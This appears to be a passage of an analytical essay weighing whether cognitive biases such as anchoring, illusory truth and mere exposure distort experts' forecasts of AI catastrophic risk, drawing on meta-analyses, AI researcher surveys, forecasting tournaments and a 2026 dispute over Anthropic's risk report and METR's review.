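Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, found that people rated supposed food additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful, apparently because those additives seemed newer to them. In another study, people expected amusement-park rides with hard-to-pronounce names to be more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting and adventurous.

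Rides with easy names seem safer but also duller, which is a problem for the argument about developers if familiarity works in the same way. A general liking that makes everything about the familiar option look better can't explain that pattern. So even if familiarity affects perceived risk, the research on liking is the wrong basis for estimating the size of that effect.

The effect on perceived risk may not exist outside the original materials. Bahník and Vranka (2015), in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it might not be risky*, reproduced it in four studies that used the same names as Song and Schwarz. It disappeared when they made up new names, which showed that the result depended on a particular set of words. They reached the same conclusion in a journal article of the same title after testing the effect across a wider sample of names. Monin and Oppenheimer warned of this weakness when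 they criticised Many Labs 1 for relying on one dice story.

The additives also differed only in how their names sounded, and nobody had repeated contact with them. The claim about developers therefore lacks good support for its central step, that familiarity lowers estimates of risk.

### Claims that people hear again and again

A different worry about AI companies is that staff who keep hearing that a model is safe may come to believe it because of the repetition. This would be an example of the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer.

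In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate how true each statement is in a list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect, corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, was g = 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, repetition would raise the average by about 7 points.

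The correction was needed because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported significant results. Ye and colleagues used a regression correction based on the square of each result's standard error. They also had to fill in missing information, including standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effect sizes and correlations for 282. Different assumptions about the missing values gave averages from 0.35 to 0.44, so the result doesn't depend much on those assumptions. Most of the studies were not preregistered. For other effects, even corrected averages have tended to exceed multi-lab results, so the true figure here could be lower too.

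The average conceals large differences between situations.

| What people saw or did at first exposure | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Read or listened passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Saw news headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Had a cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
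| Had a cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

These comparisons are between groups of studies that may differ in other ways, but the contrast between passive reading and judging truth remained after Ye and colleagues adjusted for the other factors they examined. An engineer who half-listens to a presentation about a model's safety resembles the passive readers, while one who has to check the presentation's claims on first hearing them resembles the people who judged truth, whom repetition barely affected. This protection may be brief, since some experiments suggest that it disappears after about two days.

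Telling people in general terms that some statements may be false made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition. But when people had learned that a source was unreliable or had received a correction, repeated statements seemed less true to them than new ones. These estimates rest on few studies, but they suggest that telling staff which safety claims have failed would work better than a general lecture about bias.

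Almost all of this evidence compares the same person's ratings of repeated and new statements. Only five of the 366 effect sizes compare people who saw repeated statements with other people who saw new ones. Those five average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. The claim about AI companies is closer to the second comparison, since it compares what employees believe after a year of hearing that their model is safe with what they would have believed otherwise. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs, but five estimates are too few to rule one out.

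Repetition can make warnings more believable, just as it can reassurances. But the effect is unreliable for extremely implausible statements, so repetition may do little to persuade someone who already finds a prediction of catastrophe absurd. For undecided people, it could raise or lower their estimate of the risk, depending on whether the people around them mostly repeat warnings or reassurances.

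*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model which implies that believing a claim more after hearing it again makes beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Suppose you start with even odds that a model is safe, and a tester who is right 80% of the time reports that it is. You should now be 80% confident. If the tester repeats the test from scratch, with independent errors, and gets the same answer, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. But if the tester merely resends the original report, you should stay at 80%. If ten managers at a company quote one test result, a listener who treats each mention as a new test will become much too confident.

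### Months of working with one system

A developer's contact with a model involves much more than mere exposure, because the developer gives it tasks, sees it fail, changes it and tries again. Zajonc kept rewards and punishments out of his experiments because he expected them to have effects of their own, and developers get plenty of both when they work with a model. A developer who has watched a model delete the wrong files may trust it less as they gain experience with it.

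Experience can also justify lower estimates. If a model made a certain serious error on 0.3% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 similar tasks would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A developer who has checked 1,000 tasks and found no such error therefore has good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%. A newcomer who gives a higher figure may just know less. But the evidence covers only errors the developer could have noticed on tasks like those. The danger in the argument about extinction might appear only in a stronger model or in an untested situation.

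Surveys that compare users of AI with non-users face a further difficulty, because people choose whether to use it. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom put the risk of some serious harm at 2% and half at 10%. If 80% of the less worried half take up AI but only 40% of the more worried half do, the average estimate among the 600 users is

(400 × 2% + 200 × 10%) / 600 ≈ 4.7%

Among the 400 non-users it is 8%. Using AI has changed nobody's mind, yet users would appear much less worried in the survey. The same sorting can happen inside a company if worried employees leave or move to other projects. Following the same people over time would help, but their estimates could still fall because they learned something.

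To separate these explanations, a company could randomly assign staff to three groups. The first would work with a new model for a month, the second would get only a full summary of what the first group had learned, including every failure, and the third would get neither. Random assignment rules out self-selection. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of information, and any difference between the first and second would measure what contact with the model adds. Contact would still include pride in one's own work and the habit of relying on the model, so a difference between the first and second groups would not prove that mere exposure was the cause.

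Everyone would rate separately how much they liked the model and how likely it was to cause a serious failure. If a month of use made people like the model more but didn't change their risk estimates, the concern in the 2018 list would be misplaced. If it also lowered their risk estimates, the company could run the model on a new set of tasks and see whose estimates were closer to the actual failure rate, those of the people who had used it or those of the people who had only read about it.

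## Whether the effects appear in experts and in AI forecasts

Most of the evidence on the five biases comes from students and online volunteers. It has little bearing on expert judgments of AI risk unless professionals show the same effects in their own field. The best place to look for anchoring in professionals is the law, where judges and lawyers have to turn their view of a case into a number of dollars or months.

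### Anchoring in judges and lawyers

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effect sizes from 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions. The studies included 8,549 people, 2,177 of them legal professionals. Participants read about a case or watched a recording of a mock trial, then set the damages or the prison term. The anchors included a plaintiff's demand, a legal cap on damages, and an award from a television court show.

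| Comparison | All participants (d) | Laypeople (d) | Professionals (d) | All, corrected for publication bias (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anchor or no anchor | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| A high or a low anchor | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Anchors moved professionals' judgments slightly less than laypeople's in both comparisons, but neither difference was significant. When professionals who saw an anchor were compared with those who saw none, the 95% interval for the effect was 0.30 to 0.67. That range excludes zero, so expertise doesn't make lawyers immune to anchoring. It also includes the laypeople's estimate of 0.64. These averages could still miss a real benefit of experience, because few of the studies tested both groups on the same case and 244 of the people counted as professionals were law students.

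The corrected figures come from trim-and-fill, a method that adds small studies with small effects where they seem to be missing, to balance the small studies with large effects. It added 14 studies in each comparison. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections perform poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it seems to here (I² of 56% and 68%).

Birte Englich and colleagues ran sentencing experiments with participants who included professional judges. The prison terms participants chose shifted toward a term suggested by a journalist or a computer science student, and even toward a prosecutor's demand that they knew was random. In three experiments the team published in 2006, d ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, but the largest experiment had only 52 participants, which leaves an interval for d of roughly 0.2 to 1.4. Bystranowski and colleagues call for replications of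 the original legal studies, partly to find out how much publication bias has distorted them.

Susan Franck's team tested anchoring in international arbitrators twice, which is close to a replication of an expert study. In the first experiment, with 98 people, a high anchor had a very large effect compared with a low one (d = 1.75). In the second, two higher anchors had effects of 0.03 and 0.36 relative to the lowest one. An anchor can therefore have a very large effect on professionals in one case and almost none in another.

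These decisions resemble forecasts of extinction in that nobody later learns the right answer. But a criminal sentence or a damages award is a choice, whereas a probability is supposed to describe a belief. One study in the collection suggested that a larger demand raised the damages awarded without making the harm seem worse, as scale distortion theory would predict.

### Asking AI researchers for a year or a probability

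AI researchers also give different answers when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. This seems to be the latest wave with published results. Katja Grace ran another in 2024, but a year later AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its results as coming soon. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still treats the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey.

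Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years for those who saw dates and after 17 years for those who saw probabilities.

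Only one of the two curves puts the chance that machines reach this point within 20 years above 50%, though the curves would be about the same if the format made no difference. The survey assigned formats at random, so differences in knowledge or motive can't explain the gap. The dates may have acted as anchors, with "50 years" making a distant future seem a natural answer. But people may also avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, or think about different obstacles when they start from a date, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

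Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it.

| Survey year | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap |
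|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people also estimated dates for four particular jobs and for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. That last date may have become an anchor, or thinking about a hard example may have drawn their attention to the obstacles.

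Some respondents may also have misread the question. The 2026 review explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption". If specialists can misread the question, busy respondents could too. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests replacing the single median year with a range, and gives 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts consider full automation most likely to arrive.

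The same survey's questions about extinction got steadier answers, and AI Impacts reports medians of 5% or 10% for all of them. But the median was 5% for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and 10% for the chance that this happens because humans can't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The forecasters who rated a diplomatic break plus an invasion of Poland as more likely than the break alone made the same kind of error. The gap between 5% and 10% may overstate the inconsistency, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

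This is better evidence about AI forecasts than any experiment on rivers or mountains, because the respondents are AI researchers answering questions about AI. It shows that their figures depend partly on the format, but not which format makes them more accurate.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that question format had a far larger effect on the public's answers. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of other probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X".

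The median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are reductions by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

Anchoring is probably part of the explanation. The examples were on the same scale as the answer, and the medians ended up close to the figure for the newborn president. But examples also inform people, and using that information isn't a mistake. Someone with no feeling for very small probabilities learns from the lightning figure what 1 in 300,000 means, and may then decide that extinction is less likely than that.

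The answer format changed as well. On a percentage scale, expressing 1 in 15 million requires writing 0.0000067%. Someone who just means "very unlikely" may write 1%, the smallest whole number above zero, or 5%. The form "1 in X" makes it easy to write a very large number, and people often see it used for lotteries and freak accidents.

To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see the examples. Two more groups could see only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the estimates stayed near 1 in 15 million regardless of the examples, anchoring on rare events would not be the main cause.

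The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. A risk of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100 averages about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. The public's answers in both formats may be poor guides to the risk.

Whether experts would react the same way matters more for the argument about AI. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an Institute employee expected a smaller effect in experts, most of whom already had well-thought-out views, and in forecasters who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If a change of format cut AI experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, their median of 3% would become 0.03%.

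Grace doubts that the result undermines her own survey. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, she argues, so rounding can't easily produce 5%. She also notes that researchers have observed the effect only once, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. Her argument about rounding is good, but a percentage scale could still make 5% feel low. Her last point is weaker, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The next survey could test the effect of the scale by asking a random half of respondents to answer in odds.

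### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave participants much more time than a survey does. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in AI or another threat, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

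Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If each side had considered the other's estimate as good as its own, both would have moved to about 1.7%.

Participants saw other people's probabilities for the same event over a period of months and hardly moved toward them, although those numbers should have been strong anchors. This is a problem for anyone who uses anchoring to explain experts' estimates. Participants may have been anchored too strongly on their own first estimates. But if anchoring can explain both why people move toward a number and why they don't, it doesn't predict what an expert will do.

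Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is some evidence of bias toward overestimating the danger. However, anyone who thinks that only much more powerful systems will be dangerous should also forecast little danger soon and much more later. Overestimating other people's worry is a clear error, but it doesn't show that these participants were wrong about AI.

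On the 38 short-term tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

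The forecasts of AI test scores can be checked against the actual scores, and they were too low. But a forecaster who underestimates test scores may not be underestimating danger. They could be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about how hard it is to control, or they could think that better AI will also make safety work easier. The superforecasters' larger error is evidence against their low estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that they based that estimate on slow progress.

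Forecasts since then have not always been too low, so "experts underestimate AI" does not hold as a general rule. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that benchmark results had again exceeded most forecasters' expectations. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group made up largely of junior AI professionals who expected very capable AI by 2040, and found that their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

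In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. With this approach, people can look for evidence that would settle the disagreement without diagnosing each other's psychology.

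### A panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

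The panel was not simply asked for the year in which there would be an even chance of AGI. People first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median was 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this would happen. Without that assumption, an even chance requires

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

of the probability that remains once the assumption is made. The experts' median forecasts, on that assumption, were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 62.5% point is halfway between those, or around 2057. This is a rough figure, because it combines medians from different people's answers, but it shows that the wording alone can make the headline date about seven years earlier.

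The panel's milestone is also easier than the one in Grace's survey, which included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people. An easier milestone should come first, yet the AI researchers' 2023 date for the harder one was 2047. The two groups contain different people, and the panel's question depends on a majority agreeing that AGI exists, which may take some time. Someone who compared only the headline dates could conclude that experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026, when they may just have answered a different question.

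According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute itself had to correct a misreading of this kind in a report that presented one of the panel's answers as a probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panel members would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. An expert could give that answer even if they were certain that those 23% would be wrong.

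The panel's forecasts changed as events unfolded. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. Four months of argument in 2022 had not brought the two sides together on extinction. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but forecasters who aren't persuaded by each other's arguments may still respond to the same news.

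### Company staff and the public

People who build AI may also expect more from it than the public does. For example, an AI company might ask its staff and a sample of the public whether AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and find that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public say yes.

The gap between staff and the public would not show that staff are overconfident or that the public is complacent. Staff may know about unreleased models and see how quickly systems improve. They may also have joined the company because they already expected a great deal from AI, and they have reasons to want it to succeed. The public has less information and less at stake. Each of these would produce a gap in the same direction, so the gap alone can't show which explanation is true.

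A yes-or-no question can also exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose people in this example say yes when they think the discovery is more than 50% likely, and each group's probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The staff's result then implies an average probability of about 63%, and the public's implies about 47%. A 16-point difference in average probability would therefore produce a 52-point gap in the share of people saying yes.

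One event can't show whether 63% or 47% was the better estimate, so the outcome in 2030 wouldn't settle which group was biased. That requires many questions with known answers. In an early example from spring 2026, the Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3 hours for the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast was therefore too low, but this single result about capability is little evidence of who judges the danger better.

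A critic also can't infer from AI experts' optimism that they think the risk is low. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Yet in the 2022 figures, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 2% among the public. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

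### Sunk cost and the other three biases in AI developers

None of these surveys tested whether AI developers are prone to the sunk cost effect, the illusion of control, optimism about their own risks or the mere exposure effect. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest experiments on biases in AI settings but don't report running any. Such studies may exist elsewhere, but the published case for applying these four biases to AI developers relies on studies of other people doing other tasks. Keil's research on software projects is closer to AI development than most, but the evidence from real projects doesn't isolate the effect of past spending.

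It is possible to recruit enough AI researchers for a bias experiment. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 of them in 2023, offered payment, and got answers from 15%. Each of the survey's 39 questions about particular tasks went to about 250 people chosen at random. A sunk-cost experiment could use two groups of that size and vary only the money already spent on a model. If sunk cost affects researchers as much as it affected people in the football-ticket study (d = 0.27), the experiment would have about an 86% chance of detecting the effect. It would test people who know the subject, but many published researchers don't build frontier systems, so it would still need repeating inside AI companies.

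## From a bias to a correction of a risk estimate

Even if an experiment of that kind found a sunk-cost effect in AI researchers, the effect would be an average across a few hundred people. A critic would still have to show that it had biased a particular researcher's risk estimate.

In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, everyone would put some risk at 10% if nothing distorted their judgment. A bias cuts the estimates of 30 of them to 5% and doesn't affect the other 70, so the group's average falls to 8.5%. The critic can bring the average back to 10% by adding 1.5 points to every estimate. But that moves the 70 unaffected experts to 11.5% and the other 30 only to 6.5%, so every individual estimate is now wrong.

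To correct individuals, the critic would have to know which 30 had the bias. For anchoring, existing tests can't reliably pick them out.

### Explaining a belief does not refute it

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. Dozing is an unreliable way to work out a chemical structure, but he was right that benzene is a ring. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it.

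The origin of a belief can still matter. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. People who discover they have taken it no longer have a reason for the belief, so they should drop it and look for evidence. They shouldn't infer from the pill that Napoleon lost, even though he did.

This is a debunking argument. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the general form. The premises are that some process explains why a person holds a belief and that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. Much of the philosophical debate is about morality, because evolution may have given people moral beliefs that helped them survive, whether or not they are true.

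The second premise is harder to establish for a risk estimate. Joyce's pill produces the same belief no matter what happened at Waterloo, whereas a biased expert may still respond to evidence. An optimistic developer might always give a figure that is too low but still double it when a model fails its safety tests. To debunk her estimate completely, a critic would have to show that she would have given about the same figure no matter how dangerous the model was.

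In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis argued that one must show that someone is wrong before explaining why they made the error. He made fun of critics who skip the first step by inventing Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy hears his mother dismiss his father's geometry by telling him that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an argument if they can explain why the other person makes it.

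### How much weight a biased judgment deserves

A known bias can still be a good reason to give a judgment less weight. Suppose a company announces that its new model is low-risk, and a reader had thought low and high risk equally likely. An impartial assessor would say "low" 90% of the time if the risk was low and 30% of the time if it was high. From such an assessor, the announcement should raise the reader's confidence that the risk is low to

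0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

The company wants to release the model, so suppose it would say "low" 80% of the time even if the risk was high. The reader's confidence should then rise only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The motive makes the announcement almost worthless as evidence. But 53% is still slightly above the reader's initial 50%, so the motive is no reason to think the risk is high.

The same applies to numerical estimates. Suppose one expert says 2% and another says 8%, and a reader considers them equally reliable and their errors independent. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, gives 4%. The reader then learns that the first expert is prone to a bias of unknown direction that doubles the variance of her error. Her weight should fall from one half to one third, and the combined estimate becomes

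2^(1/3) × 8^(2/3) ≈ 5.0%

The estimate rose only because the other expert gave a higher figure. If he had said 0.5%, the same discount would have lowered the combined estimate from 1% to 0.8%. If both experts have the bias to the same degree, their weights stay equal and the estimate stays at 4%, though the reader should be less sure of it. Critics usually describe the biases in the argument about AI as general human tendencies. If that is right, the biases justify wider uncertainty but not preferring one expert to another.

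### Correcting for a number the expert saw

A correction needs a direction as well as a size. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% after seeing someone else's number, and assume that her answer moved 40% of the way toward that number on a logarithmic scale. Then

log(stated) = 0.6 × log(unanchored) + 0.4 × log(anchor)

which rearranges to

unanchored = (stated / anchor^0.4)^(1/0.6)

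If the anchor was 1%, her unanchored estimate was about 3.2%; if it was 20%, about 0.43%. Correcting for the same bias would therefore raise her estimate in the first case and greatly lower it in the second.

The 40% is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic. Nobody has measured how far a number pulls experts' estimates of extinction risk, and the anchoring index from questions about rivers is no substitute. Other assumptions give very different corrections:

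| Number she saw | Unanchored estimate if the pull was 20% | If it was 40% | If it was 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 0.43% | 0.06% |

The direction of the correction is the same along each row and depends only on which number she saw. The critic can learn that number from the wording of the questionnaire or a record of what she had read, but not from a theory of anchoring. If nobody recorded it, the critic can't tell whether to raise or lower her estimate.

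The scale matters too. On an ordinary percentage scale, a 40% pull toward 20% would imply an unanchored estimate of

(2% − 0.4 × 20%) / 0.6 = −10%

which is impossible.

The correction also magnifies small errors. If the expert rounds to the nearest whole number, her 2% could mean 1.5% to 2.5%. With an anchor of 20% and the 40% assumption, the corrected figure could be from 0.27% to 0.63%. And if she was right to learn from the anchor, the correction removes what she learned.

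### Anthropic's August risk report

A dispute in 2026 provided rare evidence of both what a company believed and what it published. In its August risk report, the AI company Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the report and to other internal data, and in November it judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nonetheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

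The understatement could come from optimism, incentives, different evidence or different definitions. Someone who expects developers to be complacent might attribute it to optimism.

If optimism was the cause, Anthropic's staff should have sincerely believed in a lower figure, and that belief would have affected both the private and public versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The company's private belief was therefore close to METR's calculation, and the public sentence differed mainly in leaving out the doubt.

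It also isn't clear which way optimism would bias the estimate, because faster research is worrying for safety but good for business. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times on average, which hardly suggests that they habitually play down AI's help. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report for relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

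The August report also contained unwelcome news. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Staff could still have been too optimistic, but they took at least some bad news into account.

Incentives can change what a company publishes without changing what its staff believe. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the alarm that "about twice as fast" would cause. It may equally have wanted to impress investors with rapid progress, which would have been a reason to exaggerate. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, what people want changes what they believe. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description, in which people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it forces them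 to believe one they dislike.

The gap between the private and public versions fits incentives better than it fits optimism or motivated reasoning. It also fits ordinary editing, since people often drop qualifications when they shorten a long document, and one sentence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The wider disagreement is partly due to differences in evidence. The August report covered the period up to July 15, while METR gathered data until late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked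 only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Neither had Anthropic's reasons to play down the acceleration, so people can evidently underestimate it without a company's incentives or any attachment to its models. But Anthropic had the same evidence for its public and private statements, so a difference in evidence can't explain why its public wording was firmer.

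Anyone who uses the October estimate to judge what Anthropic wrote in August risks hindsight bias. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a city that decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. Among people told only what the city knew beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. In a second group, who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% considered the city negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference (56%).

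Definitions also differ. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. As an invented example, suppose a capability score rose by an average of 10 points a year over the earlier period, 12 a year in its fastest sustained stretch, and 20 a year now. Progress would then be twice as fast as the average but only 1.67 times as fast as the fastest stretch.

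"How much AI speeds up research" can also refer to several quantities, so two people who agree on every fact could report speedups of 2 and 10. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that if better software alone doubles the rate at which models improve, software progress must be more than twice as fast, because the growth in computing power hasn't changed. She estimates that it is two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply that labour by 4 to 9. She raises her rough estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

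The policy counts acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. People who disagree about whether the company has met the threshold may therefore be disagreeing about forecasts.

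These explanations could all be partly right, but each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Staff privately give figures that are too low | Collect private forecasts and score them against later measurements |
| Incentives | Public wording departs from private estimates in the direction that suits the company | Compare the two across many reports, including some where the company would gain by exaggerating |
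| Different evidence | The gap closes when both sides see the same data | Give outsiders and staff the data available on July 15 and nothing later |
| Different definitions | The gap closes when both sides calculate the same quantity | Fix the baseline, the tasks and the measure in advance |

The public can't run most of these tests. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the published estimates of acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Given that range, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and "not yet by a factor of 2" suggested more precision than the data could support.

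METR criticized wording and one input to a risk assessment, but it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The case is therefore not an example of a company underestimating catastrophic risk.

### The same standard for both sides

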